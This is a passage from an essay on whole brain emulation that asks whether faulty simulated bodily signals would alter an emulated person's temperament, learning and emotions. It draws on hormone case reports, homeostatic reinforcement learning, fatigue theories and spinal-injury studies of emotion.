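The defenders are right about cocaine, but their reply weakens their own case, because if a chemical in the blood can change someone's values without changing the wiring, an emulation's values may depend on its simulated blood. The thought experiment also stipulates similar inputs and outputs, so it tests whether running in software would end love, but not what a poor body simulation would do. And a quadriplegic woman's brain still communicates with much of her body through her hormones and her vagus nerve.

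The critics' argument about need is weaker. A need for care may help explain why humans evolved to love one another, but a mother does not stop loving her children when she becomes rich enough to manage without their help.

### When a state never ends

If a man who boasts when drunk stayed equally drunk for thirty years, people who met him would call him boastful. Hormone levels can in fact stay high or low for most of a person's life.

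One common way of defining a trait makes the problem sharper. According to *You never narc alone!*, a paper on personality theory, psychologists can regard someone's level of a trait as the point around which their states vary. Suppose that a person's irritability at time t is

s(t) = b + k × h(t) + e(t)

Here b is the brain's own contribution, h(t) is how far some bodily signal has moved from its usual level, and k is how strongly the brain responds to it. The last term, e(t), covers the events of the day and averages zero. In ordinary life h also averages zero, so the person's average irritability is simply b, which a good brain scan would capture. Now suppose that a faulty body simulation holds h at 2, and that k is 1.5. Average irritability rises to b + 3, although b and k have not changed. Someone who thinks of a trait as a property of the brain will say that the trait is unchanged,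 while someone who defines it as the person's average state will say that it has risen by three points. They disagree only about the word "trait", since both accept that the emulation is now more irritable on average.

Defenders can answer, as with the virtual nausea, that if the change fades once its cause is repaired, it was only a long state. Some people are born with a mild disorder in which the pancreas releases too much insulin, so their blood sugar falls when they go too long without food. Such a person might be irritable before meals all their life. A new pancreas or a drug that lowers insulin could remove the irritability, and most people would welcome that and still feel like themselves.

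Knowing whether a change is reversible helps in deciding what to repair, but is less useful for predicting what an emulation would be like, since a reversible change that nobody reverses still shapes someone's whole life.

Thyroid disease illustrates both points. Severe deficiency occasionally causes delusions and hallucinations, known as myxedema psychosis. *Sustained remission of psychotic symptoms secondary to hypothyroidism* cites a review of 71 case reports in which more than 90 percent of patients recovered completely, mostly on thyroid hormone and a short course of antipsychotic drugs. The paper's own patient, a 40-year-old woman, lost her symptoms the day after treatment and was still well six months later. Thyroid hormone usually takes longer than a day to have much effect, so the few doses of antipsychotics probably helped her recover so quickly. Doctors may also be more likely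 to publish recoveries than failures. Still, the deficiency clearly had not permanently destroyed whatever it had hidden in these patients.

Recovery depends on somebody supplying the thyroid hormone. *A Rare Presentation of Severe Hypothyroidism With Catatonia and Psychosis* (Al Ghamdi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 46-year-old woman who stopped taking it even though her thyroid had been removed. Over six months she became lethargic, withdrawn and irritable, heard voices and stopped washing. The deficiency can go untreated for much longer. The 70-year-old woman in *Myxedema Coma Complicated by Pericardial Effusion and Early Cardiac Tamponade* stopped taking all her medicines because she did not trust medical staff, and about three years later a relative found her on the floor.

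An emulation could be harder to diagnose than either woman. A doctor can measure thyroid hormone in the blood and compare it with a normal range. In an emulation, the simulated blood might contain the right amount of hormone while the model of its effect on neurons was wrong. The programmers would see a normal reading and might mistake the resulting gloom for the person's own temperament.

A deficiency may also have a lasting effect on the brain itself. In *Very early onset of autoimmune thyroiditis in a toddler*, treatment restored a boy's normal activity and his interaction with his surroundings, but at 30 months his development was still about six months behind and he could not say any words. One case cannot prove that the deficiency caused the delay, and an adult's brain is less vulnerable than a growing one. Adult traits may still change, though more slowly. *The Development of Intellect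 in Emerging Adults* describes a theory in which recurring states become automatic and alter the trait. If that theory is right, some long-lasting states would eventually fail the test of reversibility too.

### Surviving without staying the same

A woman who comes out of prison bitter is the same person who went in, in the sense that she still owes her old debts and is still her daughter's mother. But her personality has changed, and her friends may say that she is not the person they knew. The argument from states and traits gives much stronger reason to think that an emulation would be the same person in the first sense than that it would have the same personality.

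Sandberg and Bostrom list "individual brain emulation" and "personal identity emulation" as separate kinds of success. In the first, the emulation's activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and most of the memories and skills remain. The second is a true continuation of the original, so the person about to be scanned would have reason to care about its future as their own. They leave questions of personal identity aside and say that it is not obvious how the criteria relate. Neither guarantees the same temperament. A depressed copy of a cheerful man could easily resemble him more than it resembled anyone else, and he might still have every reason to care what happened to it. A personalised Turing test, also on their list, would be more likely to expose the depression, because people who knew the original try to tell the two apart.

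Survival may be enough for people whose main aim is to avoid death, even if their personality changes. Doctors restart a stranger's heart although the stranger might wake up with a worse temper. A change in personality matters more to a husband who hopes to go on living with his wife, or to a firm that wants to copy an employee because she is patient.

Song proposes a stricter standard for judging whether preservation has worked. Two versions of someone count as different if an observer could reliably tell them apart by their answers or behaviour, and the difference lasts more than 24 hours. Someone who has just drunk coffee passes because the caffeine wears off, but a copy who misremembers one letter of a password fails. An emulation whose thyroid hormone stayed low enough to alter its behaviour for a year would also fail, however well the scan preserved its synapses. But Song accepts that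 most people would also count as different from themselves a month ago, so the standard is too strict for judging someone who goes on living.

A fair comparison has to allow for the ways people change anyway. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) found that a representative sample of 887 Americans expected the main personality traits to change less over a lifetime than most other aspects of life. As the title indicates, they overestimated the traits' stability. If an emulation became slightly less outgoing over five years, ordinary change could explain it. A sharp change in the first week would be stronger evidence of a faulty body, as would the same change in many emulations that shared one body simulation.

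If differences in temperament arise almost entirely in the brain, a generic body that worked perfectly would change people very little. If glands contribute a good deal, it would make everyone's temperament more average, and the people with the most unusual bodies would change most. Engineers could make the body less generic by using the DNA in the preserved brain, but DNA does not show how age, illness and surgery have changed someone's glands.

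Asking the emulation whether it felt different would help only a little. Hayworth himself argues that if someone altered the connections behind a calm driver's temperament, the driver would notice nothing until another car cut in. He uses this to show how little of a person is present in their mind at any one moment. By the same reasoning, an emulation could sincerely report feeling like its old self after its temperament had changed. People also have strong motives to believe they are still themselves, so the opinions of old friends and records of past behaviour would be better evidence.

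### Changing the chemistry on purpose

Some supporters of uploading see an opportunity here. They see little reason for people to keep the body chemistry they happen to have, since it probably has little to do with who they would like to be. An emulation could try a mixture of hormones and transmitters designed for it, and might grow in ways that no biological person can. For example, an anxious man might choose to be calmer without becoming any more or less intelligent.

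This proposal is hard to reconcile with the argument that the brain alone carries the person. Someone who supports both cannot easily claim both that body chemistry affects only passing states and that redesigning it would permanently improve a person's character.

It would also be hard to know whether the redesign had worked, because the altered person would be the one to judge it. Suppose that the anxious man lowers his stress hormones and says a month later that he has never been happier and has no wish to go back. He would say this if the change had been good for him, but he might also say it if the change had made him careless, since he would no longer worry about being careless. Asking him beforehand would bias the answer the other way, because an anxious man is likely to be anxious about the change, and nobody has a neutral chemistry from which to compare the two states.

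Engineers could give him a better trial than any patient gets today by restoring his old hormone levels, letting him look back on the calm month with his usual anxiety, and then switching him back. His approval would mean much more if he gave it under both settings. But if he preferred whichever setting he was in, his opinion could not decide the matter. His wife's opinion might help, since her chemistry would not have changed, although she may just miss how he used to be.

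## The view that wrong signals would slowly retrain the mind

Restoring the anxious man's old hormone levels would restore his old outlook only if the calm month had left his brain unchanged, but brains learn from whatever signals they receive. During that month he might have stopped double-checking his work and seen nothing go wrong thirty times. He would not regain the habit of checking on the day his hormones returned to normal.

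On a middle view of emulation, the copy would start out as the same person, because the brain's structure stores memories and traits. But bodily signals can have lasting effects, because a state that recurs often enough alters the brain's connections. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the copy starts with the right state x(0) and the right rule f for updating it, but f includes how the brain learns. Faulty inputs would therefore gradually move x to a state the original would never have reached.

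A better scan would not prevent this retraining, because an accurate copy of a brain includes its ability to learn. The emulation would adapt to wrong signals from a faulty body as readily as the original brain would have. Programmers could switch learning off, but then the emulated person could not form new memories or learn to use an unfamiliar body.

### Reward as a fall in need

Predicting what a mind would learn from a faulty body requires a theory of how bodies affect learning. In the 1940s and 1950s, many psychologists followed Clark Hull, who held that animals repeat whatever reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, formalized this idea mathematically and combined it with reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or a program learns to repeat rewarded actions.

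They describe the body by a list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, for such things as blood sugar and temperature. Each has a set point, h*. The animal's drive D is the distance between the body's state H and its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the fall in drive:

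r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings blood sugar closer to the set point, but the same food would be punishing to a full animal because it would push blood sugar past that point.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks this kind of reward will also keep its body stable. Suppose that the animal cares a little less about each later moment, by a factor γ below 1. For any course of action that ends at the set point,

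total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start. Nothing the animal does can change D₀, so the way to get the most reward is to keep the drive as low as possible. In an emulation this link could break. The brain would still seek reward, but it would calculate the reward from whatever the body simulation reported.

The theory also has some support from anatomy. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are thought to signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and this difference drives learning. These neurons have receptors for ghrelin, which excites them, and for leptin and insulin, which inhibit them. A hormone level frozen in place could therefore act directly on the cells whose signals the rest of the brain uses to learn what is worth doing. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive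 State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on whether the animal is short of salt.

### A hunger signal stuck at one level

The simplest case has one variable, with n and m both equal to 1, so drive is |h* − h|. If the set point for energy is 100 and the present level is 80, the drive is 20. A meal that adds 10 brings the level to 90 and the drive to 10, so the reward is 10.

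Now suppose that a fault freezes the level at 80. The emulated woman eats, the level stays at 80 and the drive stays at 20, so the reward is 0. She has eaten all her life and has learned to expect a reward of 10. After each meal her brain revises this learned value, V, by a small part of the error:

V ← V + 0.05 (r − V)

With r at 0, each meal reduces V by 5 percent. V drops below 5 after 14 meals and to about 0.8 after 50, or about 17 days at three meals a day. By then she has almost no reason to eat, but she is still as hungry as she was at the start. The rate of 0.05 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the right figure for a person and a meal.

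If the programmers instead froze the level at 100, the drive would be zero. Food would gradually lose its appeal in this case too, because it would relieve nothing, but she would not be hungry. For a signal that nobody knows how to model, freezing it at the set point therefore looks much safer than copying whatever value the scan recorded. This doesn't work for signals such as cortisol, whose proper level depends on the time of day.

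Both predictions assume that the brain waits for a meal to affect the body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it usually estimates K from taste and smell instead, because dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, before digestion. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when they got it by mouth, but not when the same amount went through a tube into the stomach.

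A frozen signal has a different effect if the brain estimates a meal's worth from its taste. If the woman's brain always reads her energy as 80 and estimates that a meal is worth 10, it will calculate a reward of 10 every time. Because the reading never rises, she never feels full, and she may go on eating with pleasure for as long as the food lasts. The version of the theory without taste makes the opposite prediction for the same fault, that she will give up food while hungry. If the reading is stuck at 100 instead, the taste-based calculation gives a reward of −10, and every meal feels like eating when she is already full.

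The second would probably turn into the first, so she might overeat for some weeks and then lose interest in food. Keramati and Gutkin note that the brain can correct its taste estimates when food fails to nourish. If the estimate also fell by 5 percent a meal, V would still be about 2.8 after 50 meals and would take a little over 80 meals to reach 0.8. Friends who judged the emulation after two weeks would see a healthy appetite.

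A frozen hunger could also spoil pleasures unrelated to food. To match animal behaviour, Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1. Under those conditions, one unmet need reduces the reward from meeting another, and they cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour. If n = 3, m = 2 and the woman is 10 units short of water, a drink that ends her thirst gives a reward of 31.6 when she is well fed, but only 5.4 when her hunger is stuck at 20. Each time she drank, her brain would learn that drinking brings little reward.

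### What repair would undo

The virtual nausea discussed earlier would fade soon after someone fixed the software, but these changes could persist. When the programmers unfreeze the woman's hunger, V is still 0.8. It can recover as fast as it fell, reaching about 9.3 after another 50 meals, but only if she eats them. Someone who had learned to avoid meals might never discover that food had become satisfying again. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* describes a similar problem in depression, where people who withdraw from ordinary activity miss the experiences that would correct their expectations.

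The equation exaggerates the damage in one respect, because it overwrites the old value, whereas animals seem to keep much of what they appear to have unlearned. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating to a signal that no longer brought food, but after a rest they often salivated to it again. If people keep old learning in the same way, much of the original personality could survive beneath its retrained habits and might return faster than the equation implies.

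Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge limits to their theory. It treats set points as fixed, although they suspect that shifting set points might help explain obesity and drug addiction. It assumes that the brain reads the body without error, which makes it harder to apply to faulty readings. It covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable. They call extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge, and they mention parents who sacrifice themselves as a case where bodily stability is not the final aim.

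The last gap matters most for personality. The theory gives fairly definite reasons to expect changes in appetite, thirst and the search for warmth, but no reason to expect a woman with a broken hunger signal to stop loving her brother or enjoying crosswords, unless the unmet need crowds those things out. Even if she did stop wanting something, her values might not have changed.

### Fatigue and depression as failed regulation

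A person who stays hungry whatever they eat also learns, more generally, that nothing they do improves the state of their body. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016) propose in *Allostatic Self-efficacy* that this lesson causes fatigue and, if it continues, depression.

They start from the predictive account of the body described earlier, and add that the brain expects some variables to stay within a much tighter range than others. Apart from a constant, the cost of an error, which they call surprise, is

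surprise = ½ × precision × (error)²

An error of 2 counts as 2 if the precision is 1, and as 8 if the precision is 4. Blood oxygen has a very tight range, while blood pressure can vary a good deal, so a small mistake in simulated oxygen might do more harm than a large one in simulated blood pressure.

Normally the brain acts and the surprise falls. Stephan and colleagues suggest that some higher part of the brain monitors whether surprise is falling. If it stays high whatever the brain does, the monitoring system forms the belief that it cannot control the body. In their account, the person experiences this belief as fatigue. Unlike the tiredness that follows a long walk, this fatigue doesn't improve with rest, although resting may still be sensible because it saves energy when nothing else is working. If the failure continues, the belief can spread from the body to the rest of life, and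 the person comes to feel that no action is worth attempting.

Stephan and colleagues think that friends, intelligence and success at controlling other parts of the body may protect a person from this sequence. They offer it as one of several causes of depression, most likely to matter in melancholia, a form with marked bodily symptoms.

One of their cases resembles a faulty body simulation. Multiple sclerosis can damage the insula, which receives signals from the body. The damaged region then signals an imbalance that the body may not have, so no corrective action can remove it. They call this a "broken sensor". A frozen signal would put an emulation in the same position, except that the fault would lie outside the brain.

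The theory also implies that an error in either direction could be exhausting. Stephan and colleagues use this to explain why people with an overactive thyroid often complain of fatigue even though their bodies have plenty of energy available. Programmers therefore could not protect an emulation from fatigue by giving its simulated body extra energy.

Tests so far support the part about fatigue better than the part about depression. Hess, von Werder and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the Allostatic Self-Efficacy Theory of Fatigue and Depression Using Causal Inference*, analysed questionnaires from 60 healthy people. Those who trusted their bodies more and worried about them less reported less fatigue, and the estimated effect was similar across three statistical methods. Based on the theory, the researchers also expected fatigue combined with a general lack of confidence to predict depression,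 but they did not find this. Few of the volunteers had much depression, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

The fatigue result has its own weaknesses. No questionnaire yet measures a person's sense of control over their body, so Hess and colleagues used the answers about trust and worry as a substitute. They also had no data on sleep. Participants answered only once, so tiredness might have made them lose confidence in their bodies rather than the other way round. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* describes how fatigue and the sense of control influence each other.

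Two studies, each of 71 patients with multiple sclerosis, examined which aspects of bodily awareness are linked to fatigue. *Interoceptive and metacognitive facets of fatigue in multiple sclerosis* found that fatigue was linked to bodily awareness as measured by questionnaires, but not to how well patients judged their own performance on a visual task. Danciut, Rae and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the mechanisms of fatigue in multiple sclerosis*, tested bodily awareness directly. Patients counted their heartbeats without taking their pulse, or judged whether a series of tones was in time with their heart, and then rated their confidence. Mental fatigue was not significantly related to accuracy, but it was more common in patients whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy (p = 0.03).

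Danciut and colleagues compared many measures, so this evidence is modest. It also fits the theory only loosely, because misjudging how well one can feel one's heart differs from believing that one cannot control it. They excluded patients with depression, so their study could not test the second stage.

None of these three studies changed anyone's bodily signals. Stephan and colleagues cite experiments that did, by using a typhoid vaccine to produce mild inflammation. The resulting changes in activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere, accompanied feelings of fatigue. A simpler explanation for the fatigue is that inflammation reduces the brain's production of dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which could make people tired without any belief about control.

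If inflammatory chemicals cause fatigue, an emulation without simulated inflammation would not feel fatigued, even if its simulated stomach worked badly. If failed regulation causes fatigue, a frozen stomach could exhaust an emulation even if its simulated blood contained no inflammatory molecules. Current evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

It is also unclear whether knowing about the fault would protect an emulated person. She might reason that the software is broken and that she is managing perfectly well. This would help if she can examine and reject the belief that causes fatigue, but Hess and colleagues point out that the theory does not specify whether such beliefs are conscious. People with multiple sclerosis often know exactly why they are exhausted, and knowing the cause doesn't seem to cure the exhaustion.

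*Errors or Adaptations?*, a critical review of predictive theories in psychiatry, raises the possibility that some of these responses are adaptations rather than malfunctions. Many animals save energy in winter by eating heavily and moving little. A human brain that expected cold might likewise produce oversleeping, overeating and inactivity, all of which can be symptoms of depression. An emulation who became lethargic after receiving constant signals of cold might therefore be responding appropriately to wrong information. In that case, the programmers would do better to correct the temperature signals than to treat her mood.

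### Processes that restore balance

Brains have to cope with faulty signals all the time, as eyes weaken and glands age, and they have several ways of compensating. The description of the middle view so far has left these out.

Homeostatic plasticity is one mechanism by which neurons adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity near a usual level. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured rat neurons with a drug for two days and found that the synapses had become stronger. When they raised the activity instead, the synapses weakened. The neurons appeared to multiply all their synapses by about the same factor. If three synapses have strengths of 2, 4 and 8 and their input falls by half, doubling them to 4, 8 and 16 restores the original activity and keeps the proportions between them. Those proportions probably hold much of what the brain has learned, so a neuron could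 adapt to weaker input without erasing that learning.

Cells also change their number of receptors, the proteins that detect hormones and transmitters. They often remove receptors for a substance that is plentiful for days or weeks, and add them when it is scarce. Patients who take beta-blockers, which reduce adrenaline's effect on the heart, tend to grow extra adrenaline receptors, so their hearts may race if they stop the drug abruptly.

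These processes could help a lot if an emulation's signals were consistently too weak or too strong. If simulated thyroid hormone acted at 80 percent of its proper strength, the cells might make up part of the difference. They could do little about a frozen signal, because a neuron that doubles its sensitivity to a constant signal only gets a larger constant. The woman's brain would still get no sign that she had just eaten. A missing signal might even cause trouble, because a neuron that becomes more sensitive when it receives no input will amplify noise. Many researchers suspect that this is one cause of the ringing in the ears that often follows hearing loss.

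Learning can also restore balance. Alcohol lowers rats' body temperature. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received an injection of alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. The fall was large on the first day but had gradually disappeared by the eighth, because the rats had learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

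The experiment suggests that a brain can learn to cancel a predictable disturbance if it still has some way to counteract it, as the rats did by making heat. An emulation whose temperature reading never moved would have no successful action to learn. By the time the programmers found a fault, the emulation might have adapted to it, and a sudden repair could then produce the opposite problem, as the ninth day and the beta-blockers suggest. They would do better to correct the signal in small steps.

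The brain might also learn to ignore a signal it judges unreliable. This would limit the retraining, since the brain wouldn't learn from a signal it ignored. However, *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* argues that ignoring errors makes the brain's picture of the body less and less accurate. An emulation that had learned to ignore its stomach might not notice when the programmers fixed it.

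Nobody has measured how strong these processes would be compared with the retraining. Researchers can study how people with paralysis adapt to lost signals over many years, though these people's hormones keep working. An emulation would also have only the processes that programmers had modelled. Learning can alter a synapse within minutes, while changes in receptor numbers can take days and depend on the cell making new proteins. A model that ran well in short tests might include the learning but omit the slower adjustments, which would make the emulation easier to retrain than any living person.

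### When the brain runs faster than the body

A computer could run an emulated brain faster than a living one. If the brain ran 1,000 times faster than its body model, every bodily event would seem to take 1,000 times as long.

| Event | Usual duration | Duration for the fast brain |
|---|---|---|
| One heartbeat | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| One breath | 4 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Adrenaline falling by half | about 3 minutes | about 2 days |
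| A hormone with a one-hour half-life falling by half | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| One day | 24 hours | 2.7 years |

The emulated woman's heartbeats would be too far apart to feel like a pulse, with time for a conversation between one and the next. If a dog startled her, she would calm down long before her adrenaline peaked. The adrenaline would then take days to clear, leaving her with a pounding heart and nothing to be afraid of. Her muscles would also be slow, and reaching for a cup would take a quarter of an hour.

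The brain's daily clock would add to the confusion. It lies in the hypothalamus, so the scan would copy it and it would run at the brain's speed, going through a thousand daily cycles while the simulated body went through one.

A delay of this size would disrupt both kinds of learning described above. If the feeling of fullness normally takes 20 minutes to arrive, it would now take two weeks, and the brain could hardly connect it with the meal that caused it. The delay would also disrupt the brain's regulation of the body. The equations of Stephan and colleagues include a time constant for how quickly an action can affect the body. It is very short for the reflex that steadies blood pressure and long for hormones. A brain that has learned these times from a living body will send a command to slow the heart and expect a result within seconds. When none comes, it will have failed to regulate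 the body, and this will happen many thousands of times a day. If their theory is right, these repeated failures would be among the most tiring faults an emulated mind could have.

Much smaller mismatches might do little harm. People get used to short delays between their actions and the results, such as the lag of a slow computer. A body that ran 5 percent slow might just feel sluggish, but nobody knows how large a mismatch an emulated mind could adapt to.

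The brain could also run too slowly for its body. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found that most large simulations of neurons ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, although they expected even early emulations to run at close to normal speed. If a brain ran 1,000 times too slowly in a body that kept ordinary time, it would receive a thousand heartbeats in what felt like a second, and a day would seem to pass in under a minute and a half.

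This problem is simple to fix in a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom propose slowing the virtual environment to match a slow emulation, and programmers can likewise speed up the body to match a fast one. A body model that runs 1,000 times faster needs 1,000 times as much computing per second, but so does the brain, so the body's share of the total stays just as small. Every part of the body has to speed up together, though. If programmers sped up the muscles but not the hormones, the woman would move normally and still have high levels of stress hormones from six weeks earlier.

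A robot body is harder to speed up, because it has to move physical limbs through air. A person can reach for something half a metre away in half a second. To do this 1,000 times faster, a robot's hand would have to average about 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound. Acceleration rises with the square of the speed, so it would have to be a million times greater, and no ordinary arm would survive that.

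Engineers could solve part of the problem by simulating the heart, glands and gut at the brain's speed and using the robot only for limbs and outward senses. Fear and hunger would then develop at the right speed for her brain, but the woman would still wait eight minutes for each reach. Engineers could also slow her brain to ordinary speed whenever she used the robot. A much smaller robot would help, because a short limb takes less time to swing through the same angle, but to match a thousandfold speed-up it would have to be about two millimetres tall. A body that size would fall, grip and lose heat differently from a human one, and her brain would have to learn those differences too.

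## Does emotion need live signals from the body?

The three views of emulation differ first on whether a person whose brain stopped receiving signals from the body would still feel frightened, furious or delighted in the moment. Psychologists have argued about this since 1884, when William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in the body. On his account, the man at the gateway trembles when the dog lunges, and his fear is his awareness of the trembling. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory a year later.

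In the 1920s the physiologist Walter Cannon objected to James's theory because cats kept their usual emotional behaviour after losing their entire sympathetic nervous system. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls argues that the theory also does not explain why some events make people run away and others do not. The brain has to judge an event dangerous before the body reacts. That leaves a more modest claim, that the body's reaction strengthens or prolongs an emotion.

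Much of the evidence comes from people with spinal injuries, who can describe their feelings as laboratory animals cannot. A complete break in the spinal cord at the neck cuts off nearly all sensation from the trunk and limbs. It also cuts the brain's control over the sympathetic nerves, so a fright no longer makes the palms sweat or the adrenal glands release much adrenaline. The vagus nerve and the nerves of the face bypass the spinal cord and keep working, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. A break lower down leaves more of the body connected to the brain.

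### Anger without the heat

Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, interviewed 25 American veterans with spinal injuries. Hohmann was a paraplegic hospital psychologist and knew all the men. He chose five men for each of five levels of injury, from the neck to the base of the spine. They had been injured 2 to 17 years earlier. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one since, and to compare the feelings.

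| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Emotion overall | 21 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Men injured higher on the spine reported larger losses of emotion. All five men with neck injuries reported less fear, four of them much less. None of the five with injuries at the base of the spine did, and three reported more fear, mostly of falling.

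One man with a neck injury dropped a cigarette in bed where he could not reach it. He managed to put it out and was surprised afterwards that he had not felt afraid. Another man was in a sinking boat and knew he was frightened, but he did not feel the panic he once would have. A third still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him. He called it "a mental kind of anger".

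This third man's case suggests that an emulation's behaviour could mislead people about what it feels. His friends would have seen the same temper as before, though he felt much less. Hohmann thought some emotional behaviour is a learned habit that can continue after the feeling has faded.

Men with injuries in the lower back instead said that their fear was about as strong as before but ended sooner. One had a tyre burst while he was driving fast on a mountain road. He was badly scared but calmed down once he knew he was safe. Before his injury, that would have taken him two or three hours.

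Other changes in these men's lives might explain some of the losses. Half of them had lived with their injuries for 11 years or more, and some thought they had simply matured. A man who cannot defend himself also has good reason to avoid fights. One veteran had been unfaithful to both his previous wives and no longer wanted to be, which looks like a change of character, but he also said he was in love for the first time. Ageing alone would not explain why the losses were greater in men with higher injuries, but disability might, because higher injuries also paralyse more of the body.

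The increase in sentimentality is harder to explain by lost signals. Nearly all the men, whatever the level of their injury, said they now choked up more easily at farewells, in church or at films. Hohmann suggested that they might have a mild, lasting depression, or that coming to terms with the injury had made them more aware of tender feelings.

### Patients who reported no dulling

Later researchers mostly failed to confirm the overall dulling of emotion. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that many people with spinal injuries reported feeling joy, love and sadness at least as strongly as before the injury, and fear more strongly.

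Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to remove the biases they saw in Hohmann's method. They sent trained assistants to the homes of 37 patients with spinal cord injuries. In the morning, each patient described a time they had felt fear and a time they had felt anger since the injury, and marked which statements on a list applied. Some statements were about the body, such as having shaky hands, and others were about thoughts and urges, such as having no control over the situation. After lunch, the patients did the same for comparable events from before the injury.

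For the 23 patients who could recall two comparable fears, the average mental score rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. For the 32 who could recall two comparable angers, the mental score rose from 14.8 to 16.7, which could have been chance, and the bodily score barely changed. The patients also filled in 20 scales on whether five emotions had become stronger, quicker, longer or more frequent since the injury. The averages indicated more emotion on 18 of the scales for all patients, and on 16 for the 14 patients with neck injuries.

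Surprisingly, the bodily scores did not fall, even though these patients had lost so much sensation. People with higher injuries did report fewer bodily signs of fear, as one would expect. But some patients felt emotions in parts of the body that had no sensation, much as amputees feel a missing hand. Bermond and colleagues also suggest that spinal reflexes, once free of the brain's control, produce stronger sensations in the parts that still have feeling. The phantom feelings fit Damasio's "as-if" loop and the predictive theories, since both hold that the brain can produce the feeling of a bodily reaction that has not happened. An emulation might likewise feel its heart pound even if it had no simulated heart.

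Bermond and colleagues think Hohmann's instructions produced part of his result. Hohmann asked for a particularly notable event from before the injury but only a comparable one from after it, so the earlier event was likely to be more intense. He also conducted the interviews himself while expecting to find a loss. In Bermond and colleagues' own study, about 20 percent of patients changed their opinion of their emotions once an interviewer explained that most theories give the body an important role.

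That last finding weakens everyone's evidence, because it shows how suggestible people are about the strength of their own feelings. Hohmann also criticized earlier interviews by McKelligott, which had found few changes. Some of the same patients admitted to Hohmann that they had given McKelligott false answers because they did not want an able-bodied man to think them odd.

Both studies also depend on memories of events that were years old. If the feeling in a memory fades with time, events from before the injury will seem milder, and emotion will appear to have grown since. Paralysis also gives people more to fear, such as being unable to leave a burning bed without help, and that extra danger could hide a loss of bodily fear.

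The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hohmann's patients, like those of Bermond and colleagues, still judged situations to be dangerous or unjust and wanted to do something about them. They had lost mostly the shaking, the heat and the hollow stomach. Hohmann counted this as weaker emotion because the men did, while Bermond and colleagues assessed the mental part separately and found it intact.

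Laboratory studies avoid relying on memory by comparing patients with other people. Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues (2002), in *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion*, showed pleasant and unpleasant pictures to 19 patients and 19 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The two groups gave similar ratings for how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were, and in both groups unpleasant pictures slowed the heart more than pleasant ones. Slowing the heart depends largely on the vagus nerve, so that reaction would survive a spinal injury. Looking at pictures is a mild experience, though, so the results may not apply to real danger, such as being in a sinking boat.

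Other tests have found that some emotional abilities are lost and others are not. According to Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, Pistoia and colleagues found that people with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* concludes from the evidence as a whole that emotion is markedly reduced. It relies partly on an experiment by Jasnos and Hakmiller, who showed 24 patients slides of attractive women. Judges read the patients' descriptions of their reactions and rated the patients with neck injuries as less aroused. But all the patients with neck injuries were living in hospital, while most of the others were at home, and the judges may have mistaken a lack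 of bodily detail for a lack of feeling.

Deady, North and colleagues (2010) noted in *Examining the effect of spinal cord injury on emotional awareness* that the belief that such injuries dull emotion persists, although many studies have found no impairment. On balance, a general dulling looks unlikely, but it remains plausible that emotions lose their bodily heat, and fear no longer lingers, in people injured high on the spinal cord.

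Fewer studies have looked at lasting personality. *Neurocryopreservation vs whole-body preservation* (mingyuan and Tyre, 2021), an essay for people deciding whether to have their whole body or only their head frozen after death, describes a study that compared veterans with spinal injuries to their uninjured identical twins. The study found no evidence of long-term personality change. An uninjured twin is a much better comparison than a patient's memory of himself before the injury, because the twins share their genes and usually their upbringing. But the study had only 11 pairs, too few to detect anything but a large average difference.

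People can also remain satisfied with life long after the loss. In research summarised in NEJM, 30 men with spinal injuries, most of them injured decades earlier, rated their quality of life as better than normal. These men had evidently not become bleak, but contentment is different from intensity of feeling, and men who had coped badly may have died or declined to take part.

### A body that does not react

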